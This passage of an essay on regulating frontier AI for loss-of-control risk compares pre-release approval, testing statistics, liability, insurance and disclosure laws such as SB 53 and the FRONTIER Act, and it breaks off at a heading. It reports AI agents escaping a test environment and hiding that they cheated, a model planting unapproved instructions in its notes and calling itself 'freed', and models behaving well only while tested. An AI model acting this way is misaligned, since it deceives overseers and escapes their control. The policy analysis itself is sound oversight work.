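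The bill is better understood as a way to find out what to require. Within 360 days, the secretary of energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, and update the recommendation every year. The department would also have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to and including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, predicts that the duty to provide information, backed by fines, would amount to regulation in practice and soon become regulation in name too. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding.

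Its definitions would need to be narrower before anyone could use them to refuse approval for a model. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200 would qualify. Such a broad definition does little harm in a program for collecting data, but as a ground for refusal it would keep every existing model off the market.

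Biometric Update also reports a different objection from Daniel Ho of Stanford University. He considers testing before release important but insufficient, and he wants the government to collect reports of harmful events after release, as the FDA does with drug side effects. The bill has no standing system for collecting such reports.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. One bill tracker, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, lists no later action, but another, The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists a hearing in the Homeland Security Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing the break-ins by swarms of AI agents. Neither chamber has passed the bill,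 and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

Earlier proposals were stronger. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, so their 2025 bill is weaker than their own earlier proposal. Altman moved further from his 2023 position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

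The campaign group ControlAI has the most detailed licensing plan, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would require separate licenses to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, to run a large data center, and to build an application on a licensed model. Developers seeking a training license would submit plans for managing risk, including a procedure for shutting the system down. Developers seeking an application license would have to declare the application's purpose and sector. This partly solves the problem that a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no particular illness to be tested against. Applications very similar to approved ones would pass automatically, provided the model had gained no significant new capability. Industry fees would pay for the regulator, as they do for much of the FDA's work.

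In 2026, Senate leaders discussed letting the government block the release of an unsafe AI model, a decision the company could challenge in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would also owe a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers had taken these precautions and send government auditors to test their products, but Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described his concern as catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which might leave out loss of control. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by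 September 29.

The executive branch has already restricted some models without a licensing statute. An order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. The administration also forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process. The senators want a statute with predictable rules, partly because customers who fear sudden interruptions may turn to Chinese models. A developer could also challenge a refusal under a published standard much more easily than an informal request from officials.

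### What a clean record can prove

We can test Hinton's demand for statistical evidence with some arithmetic. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials of a model and sees no dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A regulator can then ask how high *p* could be before that chance fell below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

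After 300 tests without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. After 3,000, about as many as there are participants in a large drug trial, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 tests if one of them fails.

Even the last of these limits is weak for a product in wide use. A model that failed once in 10,000 tasks and handled a million tasks a day would fail a hundred times a day. Most of these failures might be harmless. But if one of them could lead to a permanent loss of control, a regulator would want a limit nearer to one in a billion, and establishing that would take three billion trials without a failure. A computer can run tests far faster than a hospital can recruit patients, so for short tasks the number of trials alone might not make such testing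 impractical.

The greater difficulty is that the trials may not be independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 scenarios, each run 100 times with small changes of wording. If the model always behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the developer has in effect run only 300 trials, and the limit is back to 1 in 100. Even a weak tendency to behave alike raises the limit substantially. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* at 100 and *ρ* at only 0.1, the 30,000 trials are worth about 2,750, and the limit is roughly 1 in 900. The regulator can't estimate *ρ* from a record without any failures, so it would have to guess.

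Copies of a model can act together, so testing 30,000 agents one at a time would reveal little about what several hundred might do as a group. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. In a drug trial, by contrast, one patient's reaction seldom affects another's. Patients also differ in age, genes and diet, whereas copies of a model all have the same weights.

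The trials must also resemble the situation that matters. Rats and mice tolerate thalidomide far better than human embryos do, so a bigger trial on pregnant rats would only have made scientists more confident of the wrong answer. A realistic trial for loss of control would give a model a real opportunity to escape human authority, which no responsible tester can do. Testers can simulate the opportunity, but a capable model, unlike a drug, may recognize the simulation and behave well until it ends. According to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, the agents in the July attack appeared to work on hiding that they had cheated.

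In 2026, OpenAI found a rare failure in an unreleased model. During training, the model sometimes slipped unapproved instructions into the notes that summarized its work, and in one note it wrote that it was "freed" and answered to no one. OpenAI called the behavior extremely rare, Entrepreneur reports. The company caught it, which supports testing, but a few thousand trials could easily have missed it.

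### Approval by argument

Supporters of approval can reply that regulators of other dangerous technologies don't rely on counting accident-free trials either. Aviation authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, one aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years without an accident to demonstrate this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, makes the same point about flight software. Aircraft makers instead submit a structured argument. They analyze how each part can fail, show that no single failure would bring the aircraft down, and use tests to check the assumptions. Nuclear regulators license reactors in much the same way, without requiring the 1,000 test reactors in Weinberg's example.

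The reply removes the objection that approval needs an impossible number of trials. Hinton's "very good statistical evidence" would then be one part of a larger submission that engineers call a safety case. ControlAI already asks for one in its plan.

But such an argument starts from the known failure rates of parts, and AI developers have no equivalent. If the regulator held them to aviation standards, it would probably have to refuse every frontier model until the science improved. The approval regime would then become a moratorium, which legislators who voted for a testing agency might not have expected. Hinton might accept a moratorium. He told CNN that it would be "foolish" to go on building such systems before people know how to live with them, Tom's Guide reports.

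The agency could instead accept weak arguments to keep the industry running, particularly if it depended on the industry for staff or information. Its approval would then reassure the public without making anyone safer. Critics of the FDA have long complained that it errs toward refusal, because officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug, while nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good one. In medicine, that bias leads to deaths. It is easier to defend for AI, where a mistaken approval might do permanent harm, but delaying AI would also harm patients who would have benefited from faster research.

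### The case for liability

Hawley has proposed that the government test AI models, and he also wants their makers to pay for the damage the models do. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, he said that AI agents are products and that a company should be responsible if it makes one recklessly and the agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he took no position on whether AI threatens humanity. He objected to executives who warn about the end of the world but accept none of the blame.

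The economic argument for his approach starts from the fact that a developer knows more about its models than any official does and can find out more at lower cost. A developer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to look for the cheapest precautions that work, including ones no regulator has thought of. Congress doesn't have to specify those precautions, so the law doesn't go out of date when methods change. Curl and Rozenshtein's guide to AI policy also includes assigning responsibility to whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply among its design factors.

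Liability can also cover conduct that release rules don't. A law requiring approval before release would not have applied to the unreleased model behind the July attack, but a company whose computers an agent has broken into can sue whether or not the model was on sale. The lawsuit may also reveal internal documents showing what the developer knew.

Several bills would make such lawsuits easier. Crowell & Moring list the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Both would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Hawley has also called for criminal charges against companies that know their agents can commit crimes and don't create reasonable safeguards.

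The effect of liability depends heavily on what the victim has to prove. Under strict liability, the victim must show only that the model caused the harm. Under negligence, the victim must also show that the developer took less than reasonable care. Recklessness, which Hawley proposes for design, usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer that honestly failed to foresee a danger could escape liability under his standard. Negligence also raises the same difficulty as the Senate talks, since a court would have to decide what reasonable care is for a technology whose makers disagree about it. Strict liability avoids that question and leaves the developer to estimate the risk.

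### Shavell's comparison

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two instruments on four considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than the regulator does. It is also cheaper to administer, because courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise every company all the time. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might escape a lawsuit, for instance because victims cannot trace the harm to it or the harm appears many years later.

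Knowledge of the risks favors liability for frontier AI, though less than in most industries, because the developers don't understand the severe risks well themselves. Administrative cost matters little because few companies work at the frontier, and even a well-funded inspectorate would cost a tiny fraction of what they spend. The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Investigators traced the July attack to OpenAI, but it would be hard to sue over a gradual loss of human influence to which a dozen companies had contributed.

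That leaves the inability to pay, which Shavell analyzed further in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company's model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $100 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, a court can take everything it has and still collect only a hundredth of the damage. The company's expected payment is therefore 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion.

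Suppose a safeguard costing $2 billion would remove the danger completely. Its benefit to society would be fifty times its cost, but a company that considered only its legal bills would not buy it, because it expects to pay only $1 billion. It would expect to pay the same amount if the disaster did $100 trillion in harm. A large developer could pay for harm on the scale of Hawley's examples, a hospital and a bank, so liability should work fairly well there. Even the $10 trillion disaster, at less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year, is far short of an existential catastrophe.

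### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes changes to liability law. He would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI activities. He would also let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a model does limited harm in a way that shows it could have done far worse. The developer would then pay for having risked a catastrophe as well as for the harm done.

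The size of the award depends on how likely a near miss is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. Under ordinary liability, a company worth $100 billion can pay no more than that, so its expected payment is only $10 million. If the model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, a $10 billion award after the near miss raises the expected payment to about $1 billion. The company can afford this award, and its expected payment now matches the expected loss, which gives it the right incentive.

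The same method fails for the 1% risk in the earlier example. The expected loss is $100 billion, so even if a near miss had a 20% chance of occurring, the award would have to be $500 billion, five times what the company is worth. Punitive damages therefore work best for catastrophes that are very unlikely and that usually give some warning. They also require the court to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. In the July case, a judge would have to decide how likely the agents had been to do something much worse, and expert witnesses' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. The Constitution may also limit these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be lawful. If a near miss did $50 million in damage, an award of $10 billion would be 200 times the loss.

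Compulsory insurance, which Weil also recommends, would help when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes, because an insurer can pay more than the developer owns. The insurer will want to inspect the developer's precautions first and charge less for good ones, which gives the developer a reason to be careful before any accident happens. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a version of this for nuclear power. Each American nuclear site must now have $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that covers, all the operators contribute to a common pool, for a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants. A similar pool for AI might make leading developers less tolerant of a careless rival.

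But $16 billion is a small part of the $100 billion that the company in the example already has. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, hold less than $1 trillion in capital, so no private market could cover $10 trillion. Insurers also set their prices by the claims they expect to pay, and nobody would file a claim after human extinction, so a rational insurer would charge nothing for that risk.

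Liability fails as an answer to existential risk, whatever the damages rule, because the threat of a lawsuit can deter a company only if victims, a court and something to collect will exist afterward. Common Dreams quotes Hinton as saying of AI that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance". The company's managers would die too, and that ought to deter them more than any lawsuit. But fear for his own life doesn't make a manager account for the risk to eight billion other people, and if he expects a rival to build the same system anyway, he may think that stopping would mean giving up the rewards without saving anyone.

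Charging a company beforehand can still deter such an event. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on the risk they impose. The fee would be closer to a tax than to liability, and it wouldn't depend on courts surviving the disaster. But officials would need to know the probability of the disaster to set the fee. For the $10 trillion disaster, the right fee is $100 billion if the probability is 1% and $1 billion if it is 1 in 10,000. Trout suggests surveying experts to estimate the probability, but the surveys of AI researchers show that this would produce an average of widely differing opinions.

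### Using both

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) showed that combining regulation with liability can work better than using either alone when regulators can't tell how dangerous each company is and companies can't always pay for the harm they cause. The regulator sets a minimum standard that every company must meet, and the fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies take further precautions. The minimum can then be lower than it would have to be without liability. For AI, this suggests using approval mainly to prevent disasters that no company could pay for, and leaving smaller harms, such as crashed hospital computers, to the courts.

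Approval and liability interfere with each other if approval protects a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that passed the FDA's full review before sale. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient sue over the warnings on a brand-name drug, although the FDA had approved the label. The Senate negotiators discussed stopping states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, but they published no text, so it is unclear whether lawsuits under state law would have survived. A developer protected as in *Riegel* would have less reason to look for dangers the agency had missed, and the agency is likely to miss more in frontier models than the FDA does in pacemakers.

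## Published safety plans, independent audits and incident reports

Approval and liability both depend on judging how dangerous a model is, and disclosure laws postpone that judgment. They require a developer to write down how it plans to prevent a disaster and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Some also require outsiders to check the developer's work. California, New York and Illinois have chosen this approach. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo of Silicon Valley named disclosure and outside auditing as measures that both the large developers and the safety advocates already support.

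### The reasoning behind disclosure

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophe and keep the ability to shut those models down. He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to advise the state on an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June, endorses no particular bill but sets out eight principles for one and sums up its approach as "trust but verify".

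The argument for requiring published safety plans is that the science of testing AI is immature and companies publish little of what they know. A legislature that wrote a safety method into law now would probably choose a poor one, and every developer would have to follow it. If each developer must instead choose and publish its own method, officials, academics and rival companies can compare the methods, and incident reports can show which ones failed. Bommasani and colleagues call this evidence-generating policy. One of their historical warnings is the tobacco industry, which kept its own research on the harm of smoking private while the public argued over whether smoking was harmful.

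Some supporters of published safety plans and independent audits don't want to wait for harm before acting, and they count simulations and adversarial tests as evidence. They also want outsiders to verify what companies publish, because a company has reason to describe its own precautions favorably. Outside evaluators would need legal protection for their research, and employees would need protection if they reported a danger.

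Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this strategy as one that starts with transparency and collects evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Collingridge would have seen the appeal, because a legislature can change a reporting form far more easily than it can abolish a licensing agency, so a mistake does less harm.

### From a covered developer to a revised rule

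AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill and an attempt to turn the working group's recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenues over $500 million (BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, gives the same revenue threshold). Each of these larger companies must publish a plan explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects model weights from theft, and who inside the company is responsible. The company chooses most of the plan's content but must follow the plan after publishing it.

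California does not require independent audits of AI developers. Legislators removed an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, from the bill before passing it. Developers only have to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

A developer must report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill also mentions stronger protection for employees who report violations, which gives the state a second source if a company doesn't report them. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold. From 2027, a state department will advise every year on whether the definitions still fit the technology, though only the legislature can change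 them.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls SB 53 the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union has its own law.

| Law | Developers it covers | Requirements that bear on loss of control | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The plan must address the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury | January 2026 |
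| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | A similar plan, and incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | An independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code lists loss of control as one of four. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

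The laws differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which no American disclosure statute allows.

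Companies can choose to sign the EU's code to show that they comply with the binding act. Those that sign send the AI Office their safety plan and a report on each model. They only have to publish summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk. In most cases they must also bring in outside evaluators. European officials see more detail under this system, but the public gets less to read than in California.

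Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern auditors and add no duty on loss of control. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll in a state register, through which the public could report their misconduct. The original version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defense against lawsuits over harm the certified model caused. Medical device makers got the same bargain in *Riegel*, except that their approval came from the FDA instead of a private body.

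### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), drops that reward but keeps the private bodies. It was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, and divides developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model it released and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
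- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce.

An auditor checks whether a company followed its plan, so a company with a bad plan can pass, whereas a verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and would have access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would send each report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to describe how it was responding, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on the response.

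If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, internal use or development. A first order would last up to 45 days, and the secretary could issue it without advance notice if the danger left no time to give it. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary would need a written finding, renewed every 90 days. An order would also cover models later trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a manager who did so willfully could go to prison for ten years.

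The bill would bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This clause responds to the kind of complaint the Institute for Law & AI had made, that the government was restricting an AI company with hastily assembled powers and no due process. A developer would get a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. But if the secretary was unwilling to act, the clause could also prevent a more worried official from stepping in.

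A verifier might report that a company's safeguards were far too weak and recommend improvements. The company would have to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry them out. Commerce must issue rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might require companies to act, but the phrase appears among the provisions on verifiers' licenses and may refer only to verifiers. Until a catastrophe was imminent, the main pressure on the company would be bad publicity from the redacted version of the report.

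The thresholds have a similar weakness. Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to make sure they could adjust a threshold over time or replace it with a better measure. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could match a model that now takes 10^26 operations with a ninth as many, and the law would not apply to the new model. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its threshold and can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

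Revenue is an awkward criterion too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $32 billion. The company said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A developer that sells nothing until then has no revenue, however much it spends, so it would need neither a published plan nor an auditor, though it would still have to report incidents.

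### Preemption and the bill's prospects

The bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) argues that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. That concern is reasonable when a developer must file three slightly different incident reports during an emergency.

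*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the preemption clause in the June draft, which would have covered all state laws specifically on the development of AI models but expired after three years. The clause in the July bill is narrower but has no expiry date.

Timing is a bigger problem, because preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal plans. Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and the largest companies would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce had licensed the first one. For several months, a developer might not have to give anyone a safety plan. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies and promotes audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked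 Congress to keep the state laws in force until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee, like any member of the public, could report a critical incident confidentially, but the bill would not protect that employee from dismissal. Bommasani and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a main source of information about what companies do.

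People who rarely agree have supported the bill. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that nobody can control superintelligent AI, called it a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the July text as its latest version. Jay Obernolte, its Republican author, told Saxena that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

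By December 1, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would provide some of the reporting Chan and colleagues asked for. A separate bill from Representative George Whitesides would have government testers ask companies how much of this work goes ahead without human review, according to his office. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in the next few weeks, Trahan will have to introduce it again in January.

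### Evaluators inside the company

Even an assessment every six months is slow when a new model can go from training to wide internal use in weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company while it builds and tests its models. OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on the pace of AI development.

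A periodic auditor asks for records of work already done, and the company usually knows when the auditor is coming. An embedded evaluator can see test results before anyone has summarized them and can raise a concern while a training run is still going on. Being on site also helps evaluators notice things they wouldn't have thought to ask about. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have very broad access, but they would have to request it, so they would need some idea of what to look for. Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, partly because their behavior is harder to understand. That makes an evaluator who has watched a model for months more useful than an auditor who visits periodically.

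Banking shows that on-site supervision can fail. In 2012 about 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase, but they failed to stop the "London Whale" trades, which cost the bank more than $6 billion, partly because the bank had left the trading unit's results out of some of its routine reports to them. Examiners who work alongside the people they supervise may also start to adopt their views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent this by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after a few years.

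Those inspectors and examiners worked for the government. An evaluator admitted under a voluntary pledge has only the access that the company grants, and the company can narrow or end it. The evaluator also cannot stop a training run. Congress could change that by making embedded access a condition of the verifier's license, since the FRONTIER Act already calls for "ongoing" assessment and leaves Commerce to set the minimum requirements.

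### What disclosure can stop

Under SB 53, a company could publish a safety plan, follow it faithfully and still lose control of its model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement with those it examined. It leaves open whether a law based on disclosure is adequate against catastrophic risk.

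A vague plan makes the problem worse. If a company promises to "consider appropriate measures" when a model becomes dangerous, its managers can consider some measures, reject them all and still comply fully. A company can also weaken a demanding plan, and the FRONTIER Act would give it up to 30 days afterward to publish its reasons.

Supporters can answer that disclosure gives other people the means to stop the company. Customers can leave, investors can object, and a court can use a published plan as evidence of what precautions the company knew it should take. These pressures work best on companies that sell to the public, and even then they work slowly. The better answer is to give government the power to act on what companies disclose, as the FRONTIER Act and the EU do. Without regular disclosure, a secretary of commerce with emergency powers would probably learn of a danger from news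 reports. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks even this falls short and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by amuse that opposes heavy regulation.

### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how lenient pollution auditors can be when factories hire and pay them, as had long been the practice there. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports that auditors working under this arrangement found 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, while independent checks found 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and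 the plants cut their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act contains only some of these protections. A developer could not make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither could hold a financial interest in the other. Commerce would write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and could demand a fresh assessment to check an earlier one, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. But developers would still choose and pay both auditors and verifiers, so a strict verifier might lose its client the following year. Congress could fix this cheaply by having Commerce assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers.

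The bill's treatment of failure is less reassuring. A verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the victim could show by clear and convincing proof that the verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, praises the bill for making verifiers accountable for what happens in the real world, but they would be accountable mainly through their licenses. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored it.

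One argument for immunity is that no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, so few would apply for a license without protection. If only two or three applied, Commerce would be reluctant to close one of them, and the threat to revoke a license would lose much of its force. The amuse commentary argues that scarcity would also hurt new companies, which could not compete if there were three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for each appointment.

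### Auditing without an agreed standard

Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, but AI has no equivalent, so a verifier told to check that a model is "safe enough" would have to invent the test as well as apply it. The Foundation for American Innovation sees leaving the test to verifiers as the bill's strength, because technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, while licensed verifiers can improve their methods as the technology changes. Each verifier would submit its methods to the Commerce Department for approval, and the department could revoke its license if those methods became obsolete.

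This would work better if verifiers competed to find dangers. But they would also compete for clients, who might prefer a method that found fewer. Much would therefore depend on how strictly Commerce examined the methods it licensed, and the government is short of the expertise needed to examine them.

The bill gives verifiers a legal standard, under which protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This resembles Hinton's demand for evidence that a model does more good than harm, but it is less cautious than it sounds. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits and had a 4% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $400 billion, so on a plain reading the model would pass, even though few people would board an aircraft with a 4% chance of crashing. There is no agreed figure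 for the damage from human extinction, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

The annual compliance audit avoids most of this. If a plan says that a specified team must test every model before staff use it, an auditor can check the dates to see whether the company skipped the tests. The dates can't show whether the tests were any good, and what testing can measure is a separate question, but skipped tests may be the more common failure when rivals are close behind.

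### Near misses

Incident reports are most valuable before a disaster happens. NASA has collected confidential reports of close calls from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not punish pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. This lets investigators learn from mistakes without waiting for a crash.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires harm. It covers death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer and staff deleted the copy an hour later, the incident would probably not meet this definition. The Code of Practice goes further and gives companies five days to report a serious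 cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself to an outside computer. It also treats near misses as a possible reason to update a model's risk assessment, which the company sends to the AI Office. But a company that has not signed the code can argue that it only has to do what the act requires.

California's law has the same gap. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the July attack on Hugging Face, which affected computers, would not have qualified on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, and the agents did seem to be hiding that they had cheated. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did.

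The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt and the model wasn't on sale. The bill also restores the clause on deception that the June draft had left out. But it doesn't define loss of control, so a cautious company might report every chatbot that got past a guardrail, making the important cases hard to find. A less cautious company might decide that an incident didn't count because its engineers regained control within a day. Developers that reported promptly would get confidentiality but, unlike pilots, no protection from penalties for what they admitted.

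Trahan's expanded reporting may settle some of this, but not whether people would notice smaller failures before a permanent loss of control. Disclosure laws rely on such warnings, and if a model got better at avoiding detection as it became more dangerous, people would report fewer incidents.

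## Banning or slowing the development of superintelligence

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence doubt that smaller failures will give people enough warning before one that humanity can't recover from. They want the law to forbid building any system far more capable than people until someone can show how to control it.

### The argument and who rejects it

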